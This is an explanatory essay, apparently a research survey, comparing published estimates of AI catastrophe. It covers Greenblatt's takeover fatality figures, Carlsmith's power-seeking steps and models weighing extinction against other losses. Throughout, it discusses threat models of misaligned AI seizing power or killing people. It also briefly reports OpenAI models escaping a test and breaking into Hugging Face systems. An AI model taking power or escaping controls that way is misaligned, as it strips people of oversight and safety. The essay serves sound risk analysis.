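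He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". He gave no probability for those deaths, but if his 2023 ratio still held, a 15% chance of losing control would mean roughly a 7% or 8% chance that most people die as a result.

The new figures don't show whether Christiano has become more pessimistic overall. His earlier estimate of 22% had no calendar deadline, so a 15% risk within three years could mean he just expects takeover sooner.

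Two months later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he described the chance of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He may not have changed his mind since giving the 4% figure, because 10% is only 2.5 times 4%, while 4% is 4 times 1%. He also told Patel that the risk would be well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

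At a lecture the same month, he gave a third one-year figure, "maybe 20 percent", for the chance that misaligned AI stops people "going about life normally". This covers people who are dead, enslaved or caught up in collateral damage, so it could include a failed takeover that wrecks the economy. Wilkins (2026) reported the 20% in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, but opened by suggesting that a coin toss was perhaps "the best odds" of avoiding a takeover over the next year or so. Christiano had compared the risk to a coin flip only if people developed AI as quickly and easily as they could.

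### How many people would die in a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time and would kill about 50% of people on average. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

He defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. He excludes cases in which AIs pay people for power and mostly honor the deal, so much of gradual disempowerment falls outside his estimate. Extinction means that the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. Death includes changing someone's mind so drastically, without their informed consent, that they become an extremely different person. An AI that rewired everyone to adore it would therefore have caused extinction, even if everyone were still biologically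 alive.

Greenblatt considers three causes of death. AIs might kill people to seize or keep power. They might build so many factories and power plants that the Earth becomes uninhabitable, for example because the oceans boil. They might also want people dead, or want to do something to people that amounts to killing them.

Industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to keep people alive, but doing so would require very little of them. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Ord's estimate of the loss from each year of delay supports this, implying a loss of about one part in 60 billion for a month. The AIs might still destroy nature and keep people in a shelter, which would require less of them than preserving the Earth.

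A very slight concern for humans could therefore be enough for AIs to spare them. Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least this much concern. It might come from the AIs' own preferences, or arise because aliens or other distant beings would reward the AIs for sparing people.

He gives about a 20% chance that slight concern wouldn't be enough to save most people. The AIs might be too impatient to accept any delay, or any AI that slowed down might lose out to its competitors. They might also never get round to saving people, much as large organisations neglect easy tasks that nobody there cares about much. Multiplying the 85% chance that slight concern exists by the 80% chance that it is enough gives roughly a 70% chance that it saves most people. After allowing for AIs that care a lot, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that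 expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

| Cause | Chance of very many deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AI wants to kill people or do something equivalent | 8% | 4% |
| Seizing or keeping power | Not given; 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last row assumes that expansion hasn't already caused extinction. If the causes are independent, the chance that humanity escapes all three is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. That leaves a 22% chance of extinction, which Greenblatt gives as roughly 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. This adds 26 percentage points, bringing the expected share of people killed in a takeover to about 50%.

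The 50% is an average, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity would probably die. A 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of killing nobody would produce the same figure.

### Why others expect more deaths

John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt with a forecast that puts much less probability on intermediate outcomes. He gave a 29% chance that superintelligence either kills everyone or leaves a tiny fraction of people in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

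Levin thinks people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil, and that either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. He also argues that societies limit the damage from a disaster until their defences fail, and that the damage is then far greater. For example, hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses.

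He compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce a crash that about half the passengers survive. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly compare what it would give up by sparing people with the value of distant galaxies, since today's systems often behave erratically when they defy their users.

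History only partly supports this all-or-nothing pattern. Genocides have often left many survivors. The Holocaust killed about two-thirds of Europe's Jews before Allied armies ended it by defeating Germany, but nobody could rescue humanity from an AI that already held all the power. The argument about resistance is also weaker if the AI can disarm people without killing them.

Levin calculates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. The calculation counts everyone as dying in the 29% and half of people in the 8%, then divides the resulting 33% by the combined probability of 37%. This assumes that none of the futures with few deaths, which make up the other 63%, is a takeover. If 10 of those 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, the average would fall to about 70%. Part of Levin's disagreement with Greenblatt may therefore be about which futures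 count as takeovers.

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in *The Problem*, calling human extinction "the expected outcome" if people build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They argue that such an AI would very probably pursue goals, that those goals would very probably be wrong, and that building it would be lethal. The usual explanation for why it would be lethal is that few goals require humans to exist, while humans use resources the AI could use and might build a rival to it.

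Greenblatt agrees that an all-powerful AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill them, but he puts the chance that it would care about them at least slightly at 85%. A reader who accepted most of his reasoning put that chance at no more than 10–15%. With the reader's figure in place of Greenblatt's, expansion alone would cause extinction in at least 85% of takeovers.

The reader illustrated slight concern with an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. It would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people. It would accept that loss to gain the whole reachable universe, but not to gain the solar system, so it would slow its expansion to spare people while giving them almost nothing else.

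He thought such an AI unlikely, because developers who could make an AI care about real people would probably have aligned it well enough to prevent a takeover. He thought a failed attempt would more likely produce an AI that fills its computers with crude simulated humans who praise it all day. Christiano is more hopeful, partly because an AI might have complicated, messy values that include a little concern for people. Neither side can test this on a superintelligent AI, so the estimate of extinction depends mostly on a guess about the AI's motives.

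### Disempowerment as the catastrophe

In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) considered whether AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended would permanently disempower roughly all of humanity by 2070. His argument doesn't depend on whether they kill anyone. He divided this scenario into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

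| Step, by 2070 | Probability given earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans well and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage, such as $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
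| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last step separates a forecast from a value judgement. A reader who thinks half of such futures would be good enough can replace 95% with 50% and get 2.7%, without changing any prediction about AI. Most published estimates don't let readers make this kind of adjustment.

Carlsmith's 5% is also much higher than the extinction risk it implies. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, a 5.4% chance of disempowerment includes about a 1.4% chance of extinction through takeover.

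Rob Bensinger objected that an estimate of 5% means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which he thought was far too confident. He suspected a "multiple stages fallacy", in which someone splits an argument into many steps and gives each a moderate probability, so that the product comes out too low. Small changes to each step have a large effect on the product, since six steps at 60% each give about 5% and six at 80% give 26%. The conclusion can also be true when one of the steps is false, for instance if a laboratory builds dangerous AI out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives.

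The report had already allowed another percentage point or two for scenarios outside its steps, but Bensinger still found the total too low. Carlsmith replied that his own range ran from 0.1% to 40%. He thought that not dividing an argument into steps could hide how many things have to go wrong. Another commenter, who had forecasting experience, said that dividing a question into steps usually lowers the estimate, and that this often helps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his own figure to more than 10%.

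A dispute in the exchange about what AI safety researchers believed led Bensinger to run his 2021 survey. Its median estimates were well above Carlsmith's 5%, but they covered lost value rather than disempowerment and had no cutoff date.

### Starting from past cases

The estimates so far depend on arguments about how AI will behave. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, instead starts from reference classes, groups of past events that AGI might resemble. The frequency of disaster in each group gives a prior, a starting probability that people can adjust.

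The groups, some closer to AI than others, include the arrival of unusually intelligent species, earlier inventions that seemed threatening, other proposed causes of extinction, and defective products, measured in one case by the share of meat that companies recall. For control of resources, they also include governments and corporations, since an organisation is in some ways more capable than any one person.

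The most alarming case is the arrival of humans, after which about half of all species of large animals died out. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and the other seven haven't caused extinctions. Dividing by eight lowers the figure to about 6%, and dividing by the roughly 450 species of primates lowers it to 0.1%. The estimate therefore depends more on which animals count as intelligent than on the fossil record.

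For extinction within 50 years, the average across the groups is about 4% by the arithmetic mean and 0.03% by the geometric mean. The largest numbers affect the arithmetic mean more. For example, 10% and 0.001% have an arithmetic mean of about 5% and a geometric mean of 0.1%.

Freitas-Groff reports means of 16% (arithmetic) and 26% (geometric) for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control after 50 years. The 26% is probably a mistake, because the same document gives a geometric mean of 3.3% for the share AI would *eventually* control, and in each of the four groups the eventual share is at least as high as the 50-year share. If the weights are the same, the 50-year geometric mean should be no more than 3.3%. Even so, AI control would remain far more likely than extinction on these priors.

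A 16% share could mean that AI is certain to control 16% of everything, which might leave humans in charge, or that it has a 16% chance of controlling everything, so the share isn't the same as a 16% chance of takeover.

Freitas-Groff thinks existential risk should fall between the ranges for extinction and AI control, because extinction leaves out permanent disempowerment, while AI control includes futures that might be good for people. This is reasonable for risks that come through AI taking control, but not for every failure AI might contribute to. Christiano's estimate for irreversible damage, for example, is 46%, more than twice his figure for takeover.

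### The September 2026 dispute

These distinctions mostly disappeared when p(doom) became front-page news. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Hubinger then backed him and gave his own figure of more than 10%.

Journalists looked for other figures to compare with Hubinger's. Shendruk listed Amodei at 10–25% in a table of extinction probabilities, though the 25% figure was for a much vaguer outcome. Christiano's statement, which appeared the day after Hubinger's post, concerned loss of control, but Chivers (2026) quoted it under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

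An Axios article on how AI could kill everyone included a chart showing a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030. The figure came from the study of 272 experts in which US$100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe.

One person's estimates can refer to different things. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, once called 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he put the risk "of the existential threat" above 50%. The second figure had no deadline and might include survivable outcomes, so the two estimates are compatible.

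| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years |
| Hinton, 2024 | Over 50% | "The existential threat" | None |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 15% | Irreversible loss of control | Three years |
| 272 experts | 21.5% | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 |

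Some critics rejected the numbers altogether. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and Hinton himself told CNN in August that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. Clearer definitions wouldn't make the estimates less speculative, but readers would know which outcomes they covered.

Other critics questioned what recent incidents prove. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction* that Coxon spoke out partly because OpenAI models had escaped from a test in July and broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits replied that the incidents so far had generally been security failures, which better security practices might address. The break-in is evidence that AI systems can get past human controls, but it provides very little evidence about how many people would die if they took over.

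Hubinger's figure could therefore reflect very different views about takeover. Assuming all the extinction risk he estimates comes from AI seizing power, he must put the chance of takeover above 40% if he thinks only a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone, but it need only be slightly above 10% if he thinks nearly all would.

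## How heavily each outcome is weighed against extinction

People who agree on the probability of every outcome can still disagree about which one matters most, because they may expect different amounts of value to survive it. An expected loss combines the two judgements:

expected loss = Σ pᵢ × (1 − vᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of an outcome, and vᵢ is the share of the best feasible value that remains if it happens. Extinction has a v of 0, and a future as good as people could realistically achieve has a v of 1. The outcomes must not overlap, or the sum counts some losses twice.

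Christiano's 2023 estimates include three outcomes that don't overlap, with a 22% chance of AI takeover, a 9% chance that most humans die without a takeover, and a 15% chance of other permanent failures. If nothing of value remains in any of them, the expected loss is 46 points out of 100. If 30% of the value remains after a takeover, none after mass deaths, and 50% after the other failures, the expected loss is 22 × 0.7 + 9 × 1 + 15 × 0.5, or 31.9 points. These shares are only illustrative, but with them mass deaths account for more of the loss (9 points) than the other failures (7.5 points), even though the other failures are more likely.

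A future can also be worse than nothing. Suppose one of the 15 percentage points for other failures goes to a world of extreme suffering, as bad as the best feasible future is good. Its v is −1, so it counts as a loss of 2 points instead of 1. If that world were 100 times as bad, the loss would be 101 points, more than twice as much as everything else in the sum.

The sum leaves out the 54% chance that none of the three catastrophes happens, which amounts to assuming that those futures go as well as possible. If they achieved only 10% of what was feasible, they would add 48.6 points (54 × 0.9) to the loss, more than the 46 points lost if each catastrophe leaves nothing of value.

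### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill thinks the future probably would fall that far short. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), he and the economist Philip Trammell put the idea into a model with two factors:

value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the probability that we get through this century without an event that destroys nearly all the future's value. Flourishing is how good the future would be on average if we survive, as a percentage of the best feasible future. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile, so there is only a one in 10,000 chance of anything better.

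The product comes from splitting the future into two cases. Either humanity survives the century in this sense, or its future is worth almost nothing and adds almost nothing to the total. Humanity also has to survive later centuries, but MacAskill and Trammell assume that people today can't change the chance of that. That chance therefore scales the value of every option equally, so they can ignore it when comparing options.

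If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible value. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future perfect if people survive would instead raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
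|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |

Perfect flourishing gains more than certain survival whenever Surviving is the higher of the two percentages. But somebody who puts Surviving at 5% and Flourishing at 10% would gain 9.5 points from certain survival and only 4.5 from perfect flourishing. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people with a very high p(doom).

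A future counts as "surviving" here unless its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. An AI takeover that creates nothing of value therefore doesn't count, even if the AI keeps humans alive. Many lock-ins would count as surviving, including a permanent dictatorship that kept 1% of the best feasible value. The lost 99% would count against Flourishing. An AI takeover that left 30% of the value would also count as surviving.

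This makes it hard to find evidence for the 80%. MacAskill cites Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk, along with extinction estimates of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from superforecasters. The extinction figures leave out valueless AI takeovers that people survive, which the model counts as failures. Ord's figure may include dictatorships that the model counts as successes.

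MacAskill and Trammell also argue that preventing a catastrophe is worth less than it first appears in the model, because the worlds that need saving tend to be badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Average Flourishing is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world, so the average Flourishing of the future they save is only 1.9%.

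A dangerous world can still have a good future, though. Forethought gives a counterexample in which very efficient AI software is possible. AI would then improve faster, making a takeover more likely, but the same computers could also produce more of whatever is valuable. Preventing a takeover in that world would save an unusually good future.

### What the default future is worth

The ratio of 36 depends heavily on the 10% for Flourishing. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* argues that people could create a world most of us would call a utopia, free of today's most obvious flaws, and still achieve only a small fraction of what was possible. MacAskill compares this to Cockaigne, a land in medieval myth where nobody aged and everyone could eat as much as they liked. Medieval peasants might think that people in rich countries live there now, yet those countries are very far from perfect.

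Flourishing could be high if many different kinds of society were close to the best possible one, if most people came to hold the right values, or if the people who held them could bargain with everyone else. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that any of these will get humanity close to the best outcome by default. In one of their arguments, in Forethought's essay series, they treat the value of a future as the product of several factors. If there are five factors and each reaches 60% of its maximum, the future is worth about 8% as much as the best one.

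The percentage is low partly because the standard is so high. Suppose the average future with survival is worth 100 units and the one at the 99.99th percentile is worth 1,000. Flourishing is then 10%. If the future at the 99th percentile is worth 200, using that as the standard raises Flourishing to 50% and cuts the ratio from 36 to 4. The likely future is the same in both calculations, but the second leaves out the gain from reaching a future that almost nobody expects.

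The estimate also depends on whether value keeps rising as civilisation uses more resources. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people living in peace, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. They admit that, by their own intuitions, no future would be good enough to justify trading this utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of that future. If value has an upper limit and such a utopia is close to it, Flourishing might be 90%. If Surviving is 80%, raising it to 100% would then add 18 points to expected value, while raising Flourishing to 100% would add 8.

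*Beyond Existential Risk* raises several problems for this view. If total value has a limit, the worth of a good deed today depends on how much happiness already exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations, which seems absurd. And if the universe is already full of happy aliens, nothing people do changes the total by much, so value rises almost in a straight line after all over the small range they can affect.

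It is also hard to believe that badness has a limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and a technology that would either make this hell ten times larger or end it painlessly. If a hell ten times larger is ten times worse, using the technology is right only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper gives the condition as a chance below 10%, apparently by swapping the two probabilities.) About 10^22 star systems are within reach. Suppose happiness stops adding value at roughly the scale of the common-sense utopia, but suffering never stops adding harm. Then human survival is bad in expectation if the chance that everything within reach becomes a hell is more than one in 10^22.

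Another possibility is that the best use of resources is more than 1,000 times as good as nearly all the likely ones. Evidence for this comes mostly from people's accounts of their own lives. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave the same way.

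MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the claim. If it is true, a free and peaceful human future in which people never found the best use of resources would achieve less than 0.1% of the feasible value. MacAskill and Trammell's model would then, strangely, count that future as a failure to survive rather than a failure to flourish.

### Whether people could improve it

The 72 points for perfect flourishing matter only if someone can achieve it. MacAskill thinks the weakest part of his case is tractability, or how much progress extra effort would bring. He writes that if the argument falls down, "it falls down here".

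Some ways of reducing extinction risk don't need anyone else's agreement, such as a company paying for alignment research or a foundation stockpiling protective equipment. Rules about AI rights or the ownership of other star systems would probably need international treaties. Questions about these rules may also come up only after AI has become much better than people at answering them, in which case today's work on them could be irrelevant. New research fields take years to produce much, and AGI might arrive first.

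In *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, David Manheim (2025) argues that improving the future is significantly harder than reducing existential risk because long-term trajectories are complex, evidence is scarce, and actions that reliably help are hard to find. Someone who accepts the wash-out objection would go further and say that almost nothing except preventing extinction has a predictable effect.

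MacAskill and Trammell estimate that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than Surviving but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so these two factors roughly cancel out. They put its scale at about 100 times that of Surviving. Multiplied together, these estimates imply that work on Flourishing is between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable at the margin, but they conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark" as work on Surviving, apparently because they trust the product less than the individual estimates.

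MacAskill and Trammell's estimate of neglect depends on how much people already want to survive. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, so Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies. MacAskill and Trammell expect people to spend some of that money as the dangers become clearer, whereas few people would pay to make distant galaxies better. But they acknowledge that this lack of interest also makes Flourishing less tractable. It may be easier to warn people about a danger they already fear than to make them care about something new.

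They also argue that tractability rarely varies by more than about a factor of 100 across problems. Suppose each doubling of resources solves 10% of a typical problem. If another problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. If it is 100 times less tractable, the bottom of their range for Flourishing, solving 10% takes 100 doublings, or about 10^30 times the original resources, which is impossible for any field. The first doubling might still be a good investment, because doubling a field that has almost no money costs very little.

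Their most persuasive evidence is the history of AI safety. A decade ago the field looked hopelessly speculative and had almost no organisations to work for or donate to. Now it has dozens. This shows that early research and funding can build a field, but not how far the field has reduced the risk.

### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom's older rule, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which he defined as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule sets v in the loss formula to 0 for every existential catastrophe and to 1 for every other outcome, so it doesn't require an estimate of how good the future will be.

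Suppose one project would cut the chance of an AI takeover by six percentage points, and another would cut the chance of mass deaths by five. If both outcomes count as existential catastrophes, the first project is better under Maxipok. But if 30% of the future's value would remain after a takeover and none after mass deaths, the second project is better, because it saves 5% of that value in expectation, while the first saves 4.2% (6% × 0.7).

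*Beyond Existential Risk* divides the value of any action into the part Maxipok counts and the part it ignores:

change in value = (Pₓ − P₀) × K₀ + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the value of the future if people avoid one. The subscript is x if someone takes the action and 0 if they don't. For the world government that would remove a 1% extinction risk but make the future 5% worse, the first part is a gain of 1 point and the second is a loss of 5. Someone following Maxipok would choose the world government because Maxipok includes only the gain.

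Bostrom described the rule as "a rule of thumb, a prima facie suggestion", though elsewhere he said that utilitarians of a certain kind should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority. A rule of thumb can be worth following despite a few counterexamples if people who follow it usually do better than people who try to calculate the second part of the formula. It may also be easier to agree on, since rival governments with very different ideas of a good society might still cooperate to prevent a catastrophe that would destroy all of them.

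### People alive now, and people who suffer

Someone who counts only harm to people alive today would measure losses against the remaining value of those people's lives, not against the best feasible future. Christiano gives a 22% chance of an AI takeover, with most people dying in half of that and most surviving in the other half. For simplicity, suppose everyone dies where he says most do, people living comfortably under AI lose 10% of what they would otherwise have had, and people lose 50% in the other permanent failures. The loss is then 11 points from takeover deaths, 9 from other deaths, 1.1 from takeovers that most people survive, and 7.5 from the other permanent failures, or 28.6 points in total. Deaths account for 70% of that total, compared with 43% of the 46 points lost if every one of these outcomes leaves nothing.

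EA Forum users debated these priorities in March 2025 and gave their reasons in a *Discussion Thread*. One user, who held a person-affecting view, didn't care from an impartial standpoint whether humans die out 500 or 600 years from now. This user wouldn't see extinction as a big moral catastrophe if falling birth rates caused it.

Person-affecting views don't always make extinction the priority. Another voter thought that bringing future beings into existence doesn't benefit them, so preventing extinction mainly helps the billions of people it would kill. If civilisation survives, far more beings than that will exist whose lives could go well or badly, so this voter gave priority to improving those lives. The two views differ over whether beings who don't exist yet, but probably will, have a claim on us. MacAskill notes that special obligations to the present generation generally favour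 work on survival.

People who give most weight to suffering may not see extinction as bad in itself. One voter, a negative utilitarian, believed that reducing suffering is the only thing that ultimately matters. Another thought the far future would be bad on average, so making survival more likely would produce more of it. When asked why a person with such views shouldn't try to increase the risk of extinction, a user answered that this would be hard without breaking good rules against lying and killing. Reducing suffering in the futures that do happen avoids this conflict. In MacAskill and Trammell's model, a higher chance of survival makes things worse if Flourishing is negative, but raising Flourishing always helps.

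Even a moderate extra weight on suffering can change whether a future counts as good. In Forethought's introduction to the series, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as an equal amount of happiness. Suppose 90% of a future's experience is happy and 10% is miserable, with equal intensity. Its value is 90 − 40 = 50 if suffering has a weight of four, but 90 − 100 = −10, which is worse than extinction, if the weight is ten. MacAskill still suspects that creating good futures is a higher priority than preventing ones with astronomical suffering. He expects people to miss opportunities for happiness more often than they create misery on that scale, and he thinks reliable ways of preventing such misery are hard to find.

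### Whether another civilisation would replace humanity

Extinction is also a smaller loss if another species would eventually build a civilisation, which MacAskill and Trammell think more likely than not. If the chance of this is 50% and the replacement would do as well as humanity, the 9% chance of mass deaths (treated here as extinction without takeover) counts as a loss of 4.5 points instead of 9. The loss from an AI takeover doesn't shrink in the same way, because the AI would keep control.

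These estimates are more uncertain than they appear. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, Grilo's average wait of 132 million years makes a replacement almost certain. In the same formula, a 50% chance requires an average wait of about 1.4 billion years, more than ten times as long. Crows, octopuses and dolphins suggest that evolution often produces clever animals. But only one lineage has developed writing and industry, and a disaster that killed every human might also kill the other apes.

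A replacement might not care about the same things as humans either. Someone who thinks value is objective has little reason to expect a species descended from gorillas to do worse than humans, but anyone who wants the future to reflect human values, or their own, should expect a larger loss.

In MacAskill and Trammell's model, "value" means the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe, so human civilisation adds less value if aliens would otherwise have settled some of the same space and used it just as well. Suppose the expected future is worth 10, the best feasible one is worth 100, and aliens would use half of the resources if humans weren't there. If the two civilisations would split that half evenly, humans take a quarter of all the resources from the aliens, who would have produced 2.5 units of value with them. Flourishing is then (10 − 2.5)/(100 − 2.5), or about 7.7%.

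By the same reasoning, an AI that filled space with worthless machinery would be worse than extinction, because it would keep out aliens who might have done something good there. The value of that outcome would be well below zero, so it wouldn't fit the model's definition of a failure to survive, which requires a value close to zero. MacAskill and Trammell therefore set zero at a takeover by unconscious AI with a valueless goal. They don't want to win the argument by relabelling work against AI takeover as work on Flourishing.

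### A human dictator or an AI ruler

A commenter on *Announcing*, the post that introduced the 2025 debate, ranked the main possibilities from best to worst:

1. an enlightened human society that shares the commenter's moral outlook and distributes power fairly widely;
2. human control about as democratic as today's;
3. a human dictator;
4. human extinction, with other primates surviving;
5. the destruction of all life on Earth;
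6. a takeover by misaligned AI;
7. the destruction of all life on Earth, with no aliens to use the space;
8. futures with astronomical suffering.

The commenter ranks AI takeover below the destruction of the Earth because they think aliens have about a 50% chance of settling most of the space, and would share human preferences more than the AI would. If the aliens' future were worth 20 and the AI's 5, destroying the Earth would have an expected value of 10. If there were no aliens, destroying the Earth would leave nothing of value, so AI takeover would be better.

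There are good reasons to prefer a human dictator to a misaligned AI. A dictator would probably value some things that other people value, such as friendship or beauty, and might want other people around. He might also come to regret how he had used his power, though MacAskill and Assadi point out that even a dictator who learned what was morally right might not care. But he could be cruel or vengeful, while an AI with strange goals might be indifferent to people.

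A change of one percentage point in the probability of the worst outcome can reverse the ranking, and nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and an indifferent AI would certainly produce a future worth 2 out of 100. A human dictator has a 50% chance of producing a future worth 30, a 1% chance of producing a hell worth −1,000, and otherwise produces a future worth 0. The dictator's expected value is 15 − 10 = 5, which is better than the AI's. If the chance of hell is 2%, the dictator's expected value is 15 − 20 = −5, which is worse than extinction.

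For people alive today, the comparison depends more on how many of them would be killed. Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill half of them on average. A dictator with loyal robots wouldn't need his subjects' labour, but he might still keep them alive, since most dictators have wanted people to rule over.

How bad each ruler would be is also separate from how likely each is. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* had come to think that alignment is easy and governance is hard. If so, AI is less likely to seize power for itself, and a government or company is more likely to have obedient AI that it could use to seize power. Someone who thinks an AI ruler would be twice as bad as a human one should still worry more about the human ruler if that outcome is three times as likely.

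### The 2025 debate

From 17 to 23 March 2025, EA Forum users could vote, on a scale from "strong disagree" to "strong agree", on whether extra effort does more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by raising the value of the futures in which we survive. Voters had to consider where the next talented person or funder would achieve the most. The Forum's round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as a picture and gives no totals in the text.

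A total would be hard to interpret anyway, because "our" meant Earth-originating intelligent life. If an AI killed every human and carried on, that would not count as extinction. In a post listed on EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* page, MacAskill pointed out that most work on AI safety would therefore count as improving the future. Someone whose main goal was to stop AI from killing everyone should have voted "disagree". But in his own model, preventing a takeover by valueless AI counts as work on Surviving.

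One user thought the footnote completely changed the question's meaning, and ignored it when voting "fairly strongly agree". Another followed it and disagreed with the statement, partly because he expected most AI catastrophes to leave some kind of intelligent life. Despite their opposite votes, both users might support the same alignment research.

During the week an organiser suggested changing the definition of extinction to include a world in which unconscious AI had replaced humans, but not a world of morally valuable digital minds. A user objected that this built a moral judgement into the question, so people with different values might never agree on what counted as extinction. It also wasn't clear how to classify an AI that had a small amount of moral value.

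The table applies this suggested reading and MacAskill and Trammell's model to the seven test outcomes. It also gives the harm to people alive now, for readers who count only that harm.

| Outcome | Surviving × Flourishing model | 2025 debate, with the suggested change | Harm to people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI kills everyone | Surviving, unless the AI creates something of value | Extinction, if the AI isn't conscious | Total |
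| 2. AI rules, people live comfortably | Surviving if the AI creates almost nothing of value, otherwise Flourishing | Better futures | Small, unless self-government matters a lot to them |
| 3. Control passes to AI gradually | As for 2 | Better futures | As for 2, while people live well |
| 4. A small group rules permanently | Flourishing, unless almost no value remains | Better futures | Depends on the rulers |
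| 5. Civilisation stays near today's level | Surviving if the best feasible future is over 1,000 times better, otherwise Flourishing | Better futures | Small |
| 6. Collapse without recovery | Usually Surviving | Better futures, unless very few people survive | Large, if the collapse kills many |
| 7. Deliberate handover to AI successors | Flourishing, if the successors create value | Better futures | Small, if the successors treat people well |

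Tractability was a common reason for voting "agree". One voter accepted that moving from 98% to 99% of the possible value is worth as much as moving from 0% to 1%, but thought extinction was one of the very few events whose effects would last. Another thought preventing extinction was good on most moral views, and knew of no other way to shape the future with such wide support. This voter added that visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably look bad today.

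Some users rejected the choice between the two goals. One of them, jackva, argued that few projects predictably help with only one, so settling the question would change little in practice. He also worried that publicly trading extinction off against other losses would make the community look out of touch. A commenter on *Announcing* compared AI takeover to a serious car crash, which people want to avoid both because it could kill them and because it could ruin their lives if they survived.

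## How funders and career advisers define the risks they work on

Funders have to tell applicants what kind of work they want, and career advisers have to tell readers which problems to choose. A funder can still pay for research that might prevent both extinction and a survivable AI takeover without deciding which would be worse. Some organisations state an aim broad enough to include any permanent loss, while others refer to "global catastrophic risks", a term that also covers disasters from which people recover. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $1 million a year, has run a separate programme on concentrated power, and 80,000 Hours ranks several non-extinction outcomes as separate problems.

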